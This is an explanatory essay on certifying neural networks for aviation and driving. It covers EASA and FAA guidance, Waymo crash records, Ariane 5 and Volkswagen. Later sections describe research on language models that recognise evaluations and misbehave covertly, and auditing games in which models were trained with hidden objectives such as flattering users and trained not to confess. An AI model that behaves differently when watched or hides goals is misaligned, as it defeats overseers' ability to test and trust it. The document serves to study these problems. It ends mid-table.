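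Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for achieving its objectives. Manufacturers therefore have to work these out themselves, which leaves room for new methods but makes the outcome of an application harder to predict.

### From guidance to rules

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into regulation. In November 2025 it published a draft, NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA expects the proposed rules to maintain the current level of safety. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the regulations of particular aviation domains. The consultation on the first draft closed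 in March 2026. When Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described EASA's plans in September, the agency had yet to publish the second proposal or its responses to the comments.

EASA is also expanding its technical guidance. It sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people, from assistance at Level 1 through human-AI teaming at Level 2 to advanced automation at Level 3. These levels are separate from the assurance levels, so a Level 1 system that assists a pilot can still be safety-critical. The second issue of the concept paper covered Levels 1 and 2 but not reinforcement learning. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, with comments due by 12 August. The guidance would need both additions to cover the landing network if its makers trained it by reinforcement learning and pilots had no time to correct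 it.

Manufacturers also need an industry standard that authorities in different countries accept, as they accept DO-178C. The joint EUROCAE and SAE committee that listed its concerns about machine learning in 2021 has been drafting one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues, describing the draft, gave mid-2026 as the date for the first issue and said it would cover only levels C and D. The committee had not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B. Regulators' representatives take part in the committee's work, so the restriction can't be attributed to one cautious agency.

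### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA began with particular products. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it wants applicants to use existing certification processes where these are adequate, and it settles new questions one project at a time, in documents called issue papers. It plans to start with narrow, less critical functions and to gain early experience with drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights. It will first approve networks that no longer learn once in service.

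Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude adviser went through this procedure. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its data and its training, and submitted test results showing that the network met its requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this kind of evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The network still had to meet the usual assurance requirements, even though it was only one part of the software.

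This agreement is about method and does not show that a certified adviser is flying on airliners. Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected EASA to give its first formal approvals by the end of 2025, after several manufacturers had applied. Daedalean, which helped EASA define learning assurance, has been developing a camera system that detects other aircraft, and that system was a candidate for certification. EASA's concept paper works through another Daedalean system, which guides landings by camera, but describes the guidelines as only partially applied in its examples. The public precedents therefore show more about what evidence regulators will consider than about how certified networks perform.

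The FAA has also objected that the draft standard concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the model that results. It has told the industry that applicants should define requirements for six characteristics of each trained model and provide evidence that the deployed system meets them:

- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- behaviour inside and outside the operating domain
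- expected error in use
- statistical confidence in the outputs
- sensitivity to small changes in the inputs
- completeness of the data across the valid inputs

The faulty two-neuron network in the section on software certification shows what the FAA might gain from this. It gave the right command in both tests, but for each extra metre per second of descent it lowered the nose-up command by 1 degree when it should have raised it by 1 degree. Engineers who measured this sensitivity would find the fault without understanding the weights. An auditor who checked only the origin and independence of the data might miss it.

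### Standards for cars and other autonomous machines

Outside aviation, several standards and guides rely more on a safety case. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers requirements, data, training and verification much as EASA does, but also calls for an argument that ties the evidence together. UL 4600 (2020) is a standard for evaluating the safety case of an autonomous product and leaves developers fairly free to choose their methods. AMLAS, published by the University of York in 2021, divides the work into six stages from scoping to deployment and provides an argument pattern for the safety case. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the aviation committee drew on both UL 4600 and AMLAS.

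Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C doesn't state why many of its steps should make software safe. A written argument would help with this weakness. For instance, the manufacturer of the landing network would have to explain why a million simulated landings support a claim about real ones. The explanation could still be wrong, but an assessor would have specific reasoning to dispute.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries apply, adopted Regulation 157 in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane. Under this regulation, authorities both audit the manufacturer's safety management and test the vehicle on tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must keep monitoring the system after it goes on sale. UNECE has been working on similar but broader rules for automated driving.

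### Whether a good process makes a safe product

Critics object that a manufacturer can follow a good process and still produce a dangerous network. This objection is stronger than usual for trained networks, because the same process can produce networks that behave differently. An audit of how D'Amour and colleagues built their 50 image classifiers would have found no reason to prefer one over another, although some were noticeably better than others at classifying pixelated pictures.

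Supporters reply that authorities already accept ordinary software on the basis of how it was developed. Following DO-178C doesn't guarantee a safe program either, and nobody assigns a failure rate to the resulting software. Rejecting learning assurance for these reasons would also mean rejecting the software in most modern airliners.

The reply defeats the simple version of the objection. No certification method guarantees safety, so an authority needs only good reason to think that the method usually works. But authorities trust DO-178C largely because programs developed under it have done well for decades, and learning assurance has no comparable history. A formula from Littlewood and Strigini gives a rough idea of the difference. After *n* successes in a row, the probability that a process's next product will succeed is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). This is one half when there are no earlier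 products, and it takes 98 successes to reach 99%.

An estimate of one half is too pessimistic for learning assurance, because many of its steps come from conventional development and we know something about how well those work. The new steps replace code review and detailed requirements with checks on the data, tests on a sample of landings and, where the network is small enough, formal proofs. Experience with DO-178C supports only the steps that the two methods share, so the new ones still need a track record of their own.

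Learning assurance involves more than paperwork, since EASA also wants developers to test the trained network on independent data, measure its robustness and check the version that will fly. The FAA's objection is about emphasis, and both kinds of evidence are needed. Test results are hard to interpret without knowing how the developers chose the test landings, and good records of the data do not make up for failed tests.

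### Bringing the record back

Both regulators expect to relax their limits as they learn from operation. EASA says it will revisit the exclusion of levels A and B when people have gained experience with machine-learning techniques, but does not specify how much experience is needed. It also lists "relevant in-service experience, if any" among the considerations for deciding whether a system needs extra protection. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) repeats that it will update its guidance based on operational experience, research and comments from industry.

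To make that experience informative, EASA wants developers to decide before approval what they will monitor, and to set target values, alarm thresholds and evaluation periods. Suppose the landing network's developers predict one hard landing in 10,000. A thousand aircraft landing five times a day would make 150,000 landings a month, with 15 hard ones on average. If the developers investigate whenever a month has 25 or more, chance alone will raise the alarm in about 1% of months. If the true rate doubles, the alarm will go off in about 84% of months, so the developers will probably find out soon.

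This works because hard landings are fairly common. A fault that causes one crash in ten million landings might give no such warning, and the fleet would take more than five years to make that many landings. Monitoring can still show that conditions have changed or that small errors are becoming more frequent, which might help engineers find the fault before it causes an accident.

Experience could also provide quite strong evidence about less critical functions. If 1,000 aircraft each used the Collins adviser for 3,000 hours a year, they would accumulate 30 million hours in ten years. If there were no seriously wrong recommendations in that time, and assuming pilots would have reported any, this would support an error rate below 1 in 10 million hours, the limit for level B.

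But the landing network reads different sensors, has different weights and issues commands continuously, so the adviser's hours would not count as its own. The two would mainly share a development process. A thousand copies of the adviser flying for ten years count as only one successful product of that process. By the same formula, one success raises the probability that the next product will meet its target from a half to two-thirds.

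## Whether the past record is a fair sample of the future

Ten years of flying with the Collins adviser, or 10,000 good landings by the landing network, help an authority predict the next flight only if that flight resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter. The next flight could differ because the aircraft meets new conditions, the manufacturer has changed the network, or the network behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Engineers need different evidence to rule out each possibility.

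### Ariane 5 and software with a good record

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded, according to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). Its designers had reused Ariane 4's inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's movement and orientation, and which had a good record on the earlier rocket.

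According to BTW Media's account of the board's findings, part of the software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal movement from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number had always fitted. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so the number became too large. The software responded to the error by shutting down its processor, as the designers had specified. The backup was an identical unit and failed at almost the same moment. Ariane 5 did not need this function after lift-off, but the designers had kept an Ariane 4 requirement that left it running.

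A hundred more successful Ariane 4 launches would not have revealed the fault, because they would have followed similar trajectories. Running the real unit with Ariane 5's planned trajectory would very probably have revealed it. But the designers left that trajectory out of the system's specification, and they used simulated outputs instead of the real units in the full-system tests. Furniss put the cost of the changes that followed at up to $320 million in a 1996 news report. The board wanted complete closed-loop tests with realistic data and as much real equipment as feasible, according to the European Space Agency's list of *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*.

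Anyone could have read the Ariane code before the launch, but nobody compared it with the new trajectory, so an available explanation does not always protect engineers from misusing a record. The explanation did make the diagnosis quick, and the board reported within seven weeks. With the landing network, engineers would have no line of code that shows where the limit is. They can still compare each input's range in the record with its range in the new use, and test the network wherever the two differ.

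### Alarms for unfamiliar conditions

Engineers can automate part of this comparison with an out-of-distribution detector, a program that scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Some detectors measure the distance to the nearest training examples, and others look for unusual activity in the network's neurons.

On the 10,000 level landings, the aircraft's height before the flare was normally 20 − *x*/20 metres at a distance of *x* metres along the runway. Suppose small gusts caused departures from this height with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and engineers set the alarm to go off at a departure of 1.5 metres. If the departures follow a normal distribution, about 1 reading in 370 on landings like these will raise a false alarm. On a runway that falls 2 metres in every 100, the height above the ground is 1.5 metres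 more than usual after 75 metres. The alarm therefore goes off before a network that follows the distance rule starts its flare at 100 metres, even if the engineers never considered slope.

The same detector would miss a wet runway, since water changes none of the four readings. It also can't determine whether the network would cope. For example, a network that follows the height rule would land well on the slope, but the alarm would still interrupt the landing.

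Engineers can choose a detector's false-alarm rate because they have plenty of familiar data to measure it on, but they cannot measure how often it will miss unfamiliar conditions without a sample of those conditions. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues found an example of such a miss in models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the photographs. In 2022 Fang and colleagues proved that no method can learn to detect every possible kind of unfamiliar data, so a detector needs some assumption about what the unfamiliar data will look like.

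### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, a method developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, does come with a guarantee. Suppose a program predicts where an aircraft will touch down. Engineers test it on 999 landings that were not used to build it, and rank the errors from smallest to largest. If the 990th error is 40 metres, they add a margin of 40 metres either way to every new prediction. The next touchdown then has at least a 99% chance of falling within the margin.

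If the next landing is of the same kind as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The touchdown is within the margin if its error takes one of the first 990 places, and the chance of that is 990 ÷ 1,000. This proof does not depend on how the network works or how good its predictions are, although bad predictions would make the margin very wide.

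The guarantee requires the landings to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. This is slightly weaker than assuming independent draws from one distribution, but it still fails if the 999 landings were in summer and the next one is in January. If 5% of new landings are of a kind that the 999 did not include, the predictions could be wrong on all of those, and the guarantee drops from 99% to about 94%.

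The guarantee is also an average over all landings. If strong crosswinds occur on 1% of landings, a 99% margin could be wrong in every strong crosswind. The amount of data limits the guarantee too, because *n* past cases can support a guarantee of at most *n* ÷ (*n* + 1). With 10,000 landings, engineers cannot guarantee a miss rate below about one in 10,000. To guarantee a rate of two in a billion, they would need about 500 million landings.

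Gibbs and Candès published a variant in 2021 that does not assume exchangeability. It widens the margin after every miss and narrows it slightly after every success, so the long-run share of misses approaches the target however conditions change. This is very useful for forecasting electricity demand, where a miss costs money. It is much less useful for a landing flare, because the method adjusts to changed conditions only after some landings have gone wrong.

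Neither tool can show in advance that a record covers a new airport. Real or simulated trials there are better evidence, provided the engineers check that the readings in service stay within the range of the trials.

### The robotaxi record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest current record of driving without a human at the wheel. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety website. The cars rely on neural networks, but also on conventional software, several kinds of sensor and remote staff, so the record reflects how all of these perform together.

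Waymo's researchers compare the crashes that the company must report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) with a crash rate for human drivers. They calculate the human rate from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of these are never reported to the police. In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. They found no type in which Waymo did significantly worse than people.

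Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, used a different method. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. After excluding events such as contact with a parking-gate arm, they judged only 22% to be possibly reportable. They then compared 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 900,509 police-reported crash involvements of human drivers.

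| Comparison | Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million miles | Reportable to police | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million miles | Injury | 81% | 68–89% |
| Kusano and colleagues, 56.7 million miles | Injury, between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87–99% |
| Waymo's website, 271.3 million miles | Injury | 82% | 79–85% |
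| Waymo's website, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals in the last two rows are rough calculations from Waymo's crash counts and treat the human rates as exact. The injury result does not depend heavily on the correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

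Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that, according to some critics, comparing new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data weaken this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers generally and 90% fewer than for human drivers in the latest cars. Waymo conducted that study with the insurer Swiss Re, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

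Nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. But the cars also had fewer crashes of all severities, so empty cars can't account for the whole difference.

### Deaths and new cities

The record is much less informative about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million Waymo miles they studied. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 0.022 per million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have a 33% chance (e^(−1.1)) of having none.

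At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had only three crashes causing serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The company does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. Its 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths. The large reduction in serious injuries is still a reason to expect fewer deaths, since speeding and drunk driving cause both. That inference would fail if Waymo's cars had a rare fault that usually killed people.

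The figures for separate cities are better evidence about new surroundings than the total.

| Area | Miles to June 2026 | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
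| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between areas than the human rate. Someone who had known only the Phoenix and San Francisco figures could have predicted the rates in the other three areas fairly well. But early results in a new city can also be misleadingly poor. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure was based on only two crashes.

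This evidence does not cover driving on snow, which rarely falls in these cities, or on freeways, which the comparison excludes. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo does not yet operate. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates reliably. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing only the mix of crash types across companies. The mix is consistent with Waymo's intersection results, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often than people do.

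### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for one, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Austin's school district then reported more cases. By 11 December it had recorded 20 since the start of the school year, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

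Waymo found a software problem that could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said its cars now handled these situations better than people. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district said that five violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had reassured it about software updates. Since that letter came 12 days before the 17 November update, the five violations don't by themselves show that the update failed. In December Waymo formally recalled the software of 3,067 cars.

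Another car passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board says in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), that the car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus, and nobody crashed.

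These violations hardly affect the comparisons in the table, which count crashes. The cars had an excellent record of avoiding crashes, but that record gave almost no information about whether they obeyed this rule. According to Infobae, Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has objected that such summary figures can play down unusual cases. The objection is fair, though it applies to how people use the figures and does not show that the figures are wrong.

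Investigators also can't tell from twenty violations how often the cars behaved correctly. To judge whether the recall worked, they would need to know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered before and after it. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 results in a violation. The test would also have to include the remote assistants, because in January the car had stopped and a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer.

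### Which version owns the record

Waymo has changed its software and hardware repeatedly, so its 271.3 million miles combine many versions. On its website, the company argues that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each, and that recent versions account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown. It adds that researchers have often pooled data from several manufacturers' cars to study technologies such as automatic emergency braking.

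Pooling the record across software versions makes sense for judging whether Waymo's service has reduced injuries so far. But a future passenger will ride with one version, perhaps a new one, and for that passenger the pooled record is mostly evidence that Waymo is good at building, checking and releasing versions. It therefore supports certifying the development process at least as much as relying on a product's record. Waymo also assesses the safety of a new release separately, using tests and a safety case, before putting it into service.

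A new software version can build its own record fairly quickly in a fleet this large. Waymo's total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the fleet drove about 100 million miles in the next six months, or nearly 4 million a week. Human drivers in its areas have about 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it has a lower rate, a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles (3 ÷ 0.21) without such a crash, which would take about four weeks if every car ran it. For fatal crashes alone, which human drivers have at a rate of 0.022 per million miles, it would need 136 million miles and about eight months. Waymo might well have updated the software again by then.

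Statisticians can let a new version inherit part of the old one's record. In one method, the *power prior*, they count the old crashes and miles at a discount *w* between 0 and 1:

estimated rate = (new crashes + *w* × old crashes) ÷ (new miles + *w* × old miles)

Suppose an old version had 50 injury crashes in 100 million miles, and a new one has had 8 in its first 10 million.

| Discount *w* | What it assumes | Estimated crashes per million miles |
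|---|---|---|
| 1 | The old record counts fully | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | Ten old miles count as one new mile | 0.65 |
| 0 | The old record is irrelevant | 0.80 |

With so few new miles, the answer depends largely on the choice of *w*. Statisticians can base *w* partly on how well the two records agree, but they also need to know what changed. If programmers altered only the function that handles school buses, they can argue that the rest of the record still applies. Developers who retrained a landing network could not make that argument. They would have to compare the old and new networks' commands across the operating domain before relying on much of the old record.

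Littlewood, Strigini and two colleagues showed in 2020 that assessors can be too optimistic if they apply their beliefs about an old version's reliability to a new one, even when the new version is no worse. Suppose assessors think that the old landing network is equally likely to be faultless or to fail on one landing in 100. Retraining improves it, so that any fault now causes a failure on only one landing in 10,000. The new network then makes 1,000 landings without failure. Assessors who kept their old beliefs would be almost certain that it is faultless, but the probability is only about 52%.

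With their beliefs about the old network, the assessors will be almost certain that the new one is faultless, because a network that failed once in 100 landings would complete 1,000 without failing only about four times in 100,000. But a network that fails once in 10,000 landings would do so 90% of the time. The correct probability that the new network has a fault is therefore

0.905 ÷ (1 + 0.905) ≈ 47.5%

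The figure was 50% before the landings, so the assessors have learned very little from them. The improvement made the network safer but also made its remaining fault harder to find.

An authority could do a lot to settle which software version a past record belongs to by requiring manufacturers to record every mile, failure and rule violation by version. It would also need the manufacturers' reasons for thinking that a change did not affect the rest of the system's behaviour, and test results that support those reasons.

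### Volkswagen's emissions software

Even if a system stays the same and meets ordinary conditions, its record can be misleading if it behaves differently during tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test. The engine controller applied the emission controls fully during the test but much more weakly on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

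The cars had passed their certification tests, but a thousand more passes in the same laboratory would have given no evidence about their emissions on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them normally. The European Union has since added emissions tests on public roads to its approval process. These tests give better evidence than a longer laboratory record because their conditions are much closer to normal driving.

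### Language models that notice a test

Engineers at Volkswagen wrote the deceptive behaviour on purpose. Researchers worry that training could unintentionally produce similar behaviour in language models, since a model reads a description of its situation and can pick up signs that the situation is artificial.

In work published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, searched the reasoning that models write before they answer for remarks showing that a model thought it was being evaluated. In one experimental run, the rate of such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also found causal evidence that this awareness makes models less likely to act covertly, for instance by withholding relevant information.

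How much this distorts a test record depends on which tests a model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *b* of the situations that it takes for real, and never in those that it takes for tests. If it recognises a share *s* of the tests, whatever they are about, testers will observe misbehaviour at a rate of

(1 − *s*) × *b*

If *s* is 20.6%, the true rate is 1.26 times the observed rate, an error the testers could easily allow for, but at 99% it is 100 times the observed rate. The 1.26 figure also assumes that a model is equally likely to recognise a test whether or not the test tempts it to misbehave. A model might mainly recognise the tests that give it a chance to do something seriously wrong, because these tend to look the most contrived, and the record would then be least reliable for serious misbehaviour. Relying on remarks in the model's written reasoning may also miss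 some cases of recognition, since a model need not write down everything that affects its answer.

By 2026 the problem had led Apollo Research to decide against a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's safety tests. In preliminary tests, the model remarked so often that it might be in an evaluation that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Good behaviour in those tests was therefore weak evidence either way about how the model would behave elsewhere, which is close to the situation in Santos-Grueiro's proof. None of this is evidence that the model would behave badly outside the tests.

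Developers can get better evidence by making tests more realistic and by checking, with suitable privacy protections, how models behave in ordinary use. If misbehaviour is about equally common in tests and in ordinary use, the tests are probably a fair sample for the kinds of behaviour the checks can detect.

### Whether a landing network could do the same

The landing network has no concept of a test and no hand-written rule for recognising one. If it keeps no memory of earlier readings, the frozen network gives the same command for the same four readings in a simulator, on a test flight with inspectors on board, and on a routine flight. Its commands can differ between tests and routine flights only if the readings differ, so for this network the worry about unobserved behaviour becomes the earlier worry about surroundings.

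A simulator might produce perfectly smooth height readings, whereas a real altimeter's readings jitter. A network that learned to land in the simulator could depend on that smoothness and do worse in service, even if it never represented that it was being tested.

Engineers can measure how large such a difference could be. They take equal numbers of landings from tests and from service, and train a program to guess from the readings alone which is which. Suppose that even the best possible program is right only 51% of the time. Then the share of landings whose readings show a failure can differ between tests and service by at most

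2 × 51% − 100% = 2 percentage points

If the failure rate in service were more than two points above the rate in tests, a program could beat 51% by guessing "service" whenever it found a failure. A two-point margin is far too coarse for a landing system, and engineers can try only the programs they have, which may not include the best possible one. But a program that guessed right 80% of the time would be a clear warning that the tests do not resemble service, and engineers could then look for the differences it had detected.

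A controller with a camera needs more care, because it might respond to the cones and markings of a test track. A driving system that includes a language model would be closer to the cases Apollo Research studied. With any of these systems, people may behave differently during a test even if the network doesn't. Pilots who know they are in a trial are likely to watch the landing network closely and take over early. To find out how the network performs with ordinary crews, the airline would have to keep collecting data after the trial, including every landing on which the pilots took over and what the network was commanding when they did.

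## Whether looking inside a network helps to predict its failures

Engineers can detect that a network is meeting new conditions by comparing the conditions in service with those in its tests, but this doesn't tell them what the network will do. People who want an explanation for a network's performance record expect to find the answer in the network's inner workings. This is partly an empirical claim, because if it is true, engineers who have an explanation should be able to predict failures that engineers with only test results would miss.

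The evidence is hard to interpret because "explanation" can mean three things. It can be a description of a network's output made after the fact, such as a heat map. It can be a model simple enough for people to read in full. Or it can come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal parts of a network that produce an output.

### Heat maps

A heat map, or saliency map, marks the parts of an input that mattered most to one output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, or how much the output would change if any one pixel or reading changed slightly. For the landing network, a gradient could reveal the distance rule, because just before the flare a small change in distance, but not in height, would alter the command. Engineers would have to calculate the gradient near that moment, since earlier in the approach neither change would have much effect.

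Heat maps can hide a fault because many of them show the size of each input's effect but not its sign. The sound and faulty two-neuron networks from the section on software certification respond equally strongly to the rate of descent, but in opposite directions. On such a map, the rate of descent would look equally influential in both networks.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether popular heat maps depend on the network. They took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map that explains how the trained network recognises a bird should change. Maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards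 negative values while calculating the gradient, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that draws outlines without any trained model.

Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its maps still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but their correlation with the original maps fell to about zero when signs were included. Someone judging the maps by eye could have mistaken a randomised network for a working one.

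Later work made the results for particular methods less certain. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that left the gradients unmodified reacted to random weights, which fits the original result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. If each image contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object because there is little else to mark. Guided backpropagation passed when the paper used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label.

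Passing the test shows only that a method's maps depend on the network's weights. Even a perfectly accurate gradient describes only the effect of small changes around one input, and the failures that concern a certification authority may occur on inputs very different from those in any logged landing.

### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that developers should avoid the problem by using a model people can read. She reasoned that an after-the-fact explanation can't match the black box everywhere, or it would be the same model and nobody would need the black box. If a simplified account of the landing network agrees with it on 99.9% of landings, it is wrong about 10 of the 10,000, and those could easily be the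 unusual landings that engineers most want to understand.

Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the inputs are a modest number of meaningful quantities. Her best-known example is a set of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that may use more than 130 factors. Her argument applies fairly well to the landing network, which takes only four readings, each meaningful to a pilot. It is much weaker for a network that takes camera images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own.

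A controller also has to issue a good command at every moment, which is harder to do with a few rules than sorting people into two groups. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama trained a neural network and then trained a decision tree to imitate it. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the height is below 15 metres, until it reaches a command. The method collects examples from situations that arise when the tree is in control, and gives more weight to those where a wrong choice would do the most harm.

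For the video game Pong, with the positions of the ball and paddle as inputs, a decision tree of 769 nodes got a perfect score. For a simulated running robot, a tree of 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189. For a simpler version of Pong, a checking program proved that a tree never lost, and also found a case in which a tree would have missed the ball.

So the loss of performance can be small, but the trees were no longer easy to read. As a rough estimate, if a tree gives one fixed command in each region, and smooth control requires dividing each of the landing network's four readings into 20 ranges, the tree needs 20⁴ = 160,000 regions. An engineer could trace any single command through about 18 questions, which would be useful after an accident, but nobody could read the whole tree and notice that it mishandles sloping runways. A program could check the tree for that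 fault, but a program can now check the small network as well.

The full benefit also requires replacing the network with the tree. If the network still flies the aircraft and the tree only describes the network, Rudin's objection applies to the tree.

### Features and circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability keep the network and try to work out how it computes its outputs. They start from its activations, the numbers its neurons produce for a given input. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations *x* as a sum of simpler patterns:

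*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises both errors in the sum and large values of *f*, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. A circuit is a set of features and connections that together produce an output.

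Engineers may mislabel a feature, so the best evidence of what it does comes from changing it and observing the effect. In the landing network, they could replace the activity that seems to represent distance with its value from another moment of the approach and leave everything else alone. If the flare then starts at a different point, the network uses distance to time it.

In at least one clear case, looking inside a network led researchers to a failure they hadn't observed. In 2019, Shan Carter and colleagues mapped the features of an image classifier and noticed that the features it used for great white sharks included something like the stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier labelled it a great white shark. This is the kind of prediction an authority would want. But it is a selected success, reported without a count of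 failed predictions or a comparison with people who only ran tests.

### Searching for planted faults

Auditing games provide that comparison. Researchers train a fault into a language model and ask investigators to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early game in 2025, in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, failed. The successful teams had both the training data and the model's internals, so the result doesn't show how much access to the internals helped.

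Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger test. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden faults, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. They planted each fault in two ways and combined each way with two methods of training the model not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each examination with ten guesses, any one of which could count as a success.

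| What the investigator could use | Audits that found the fault |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
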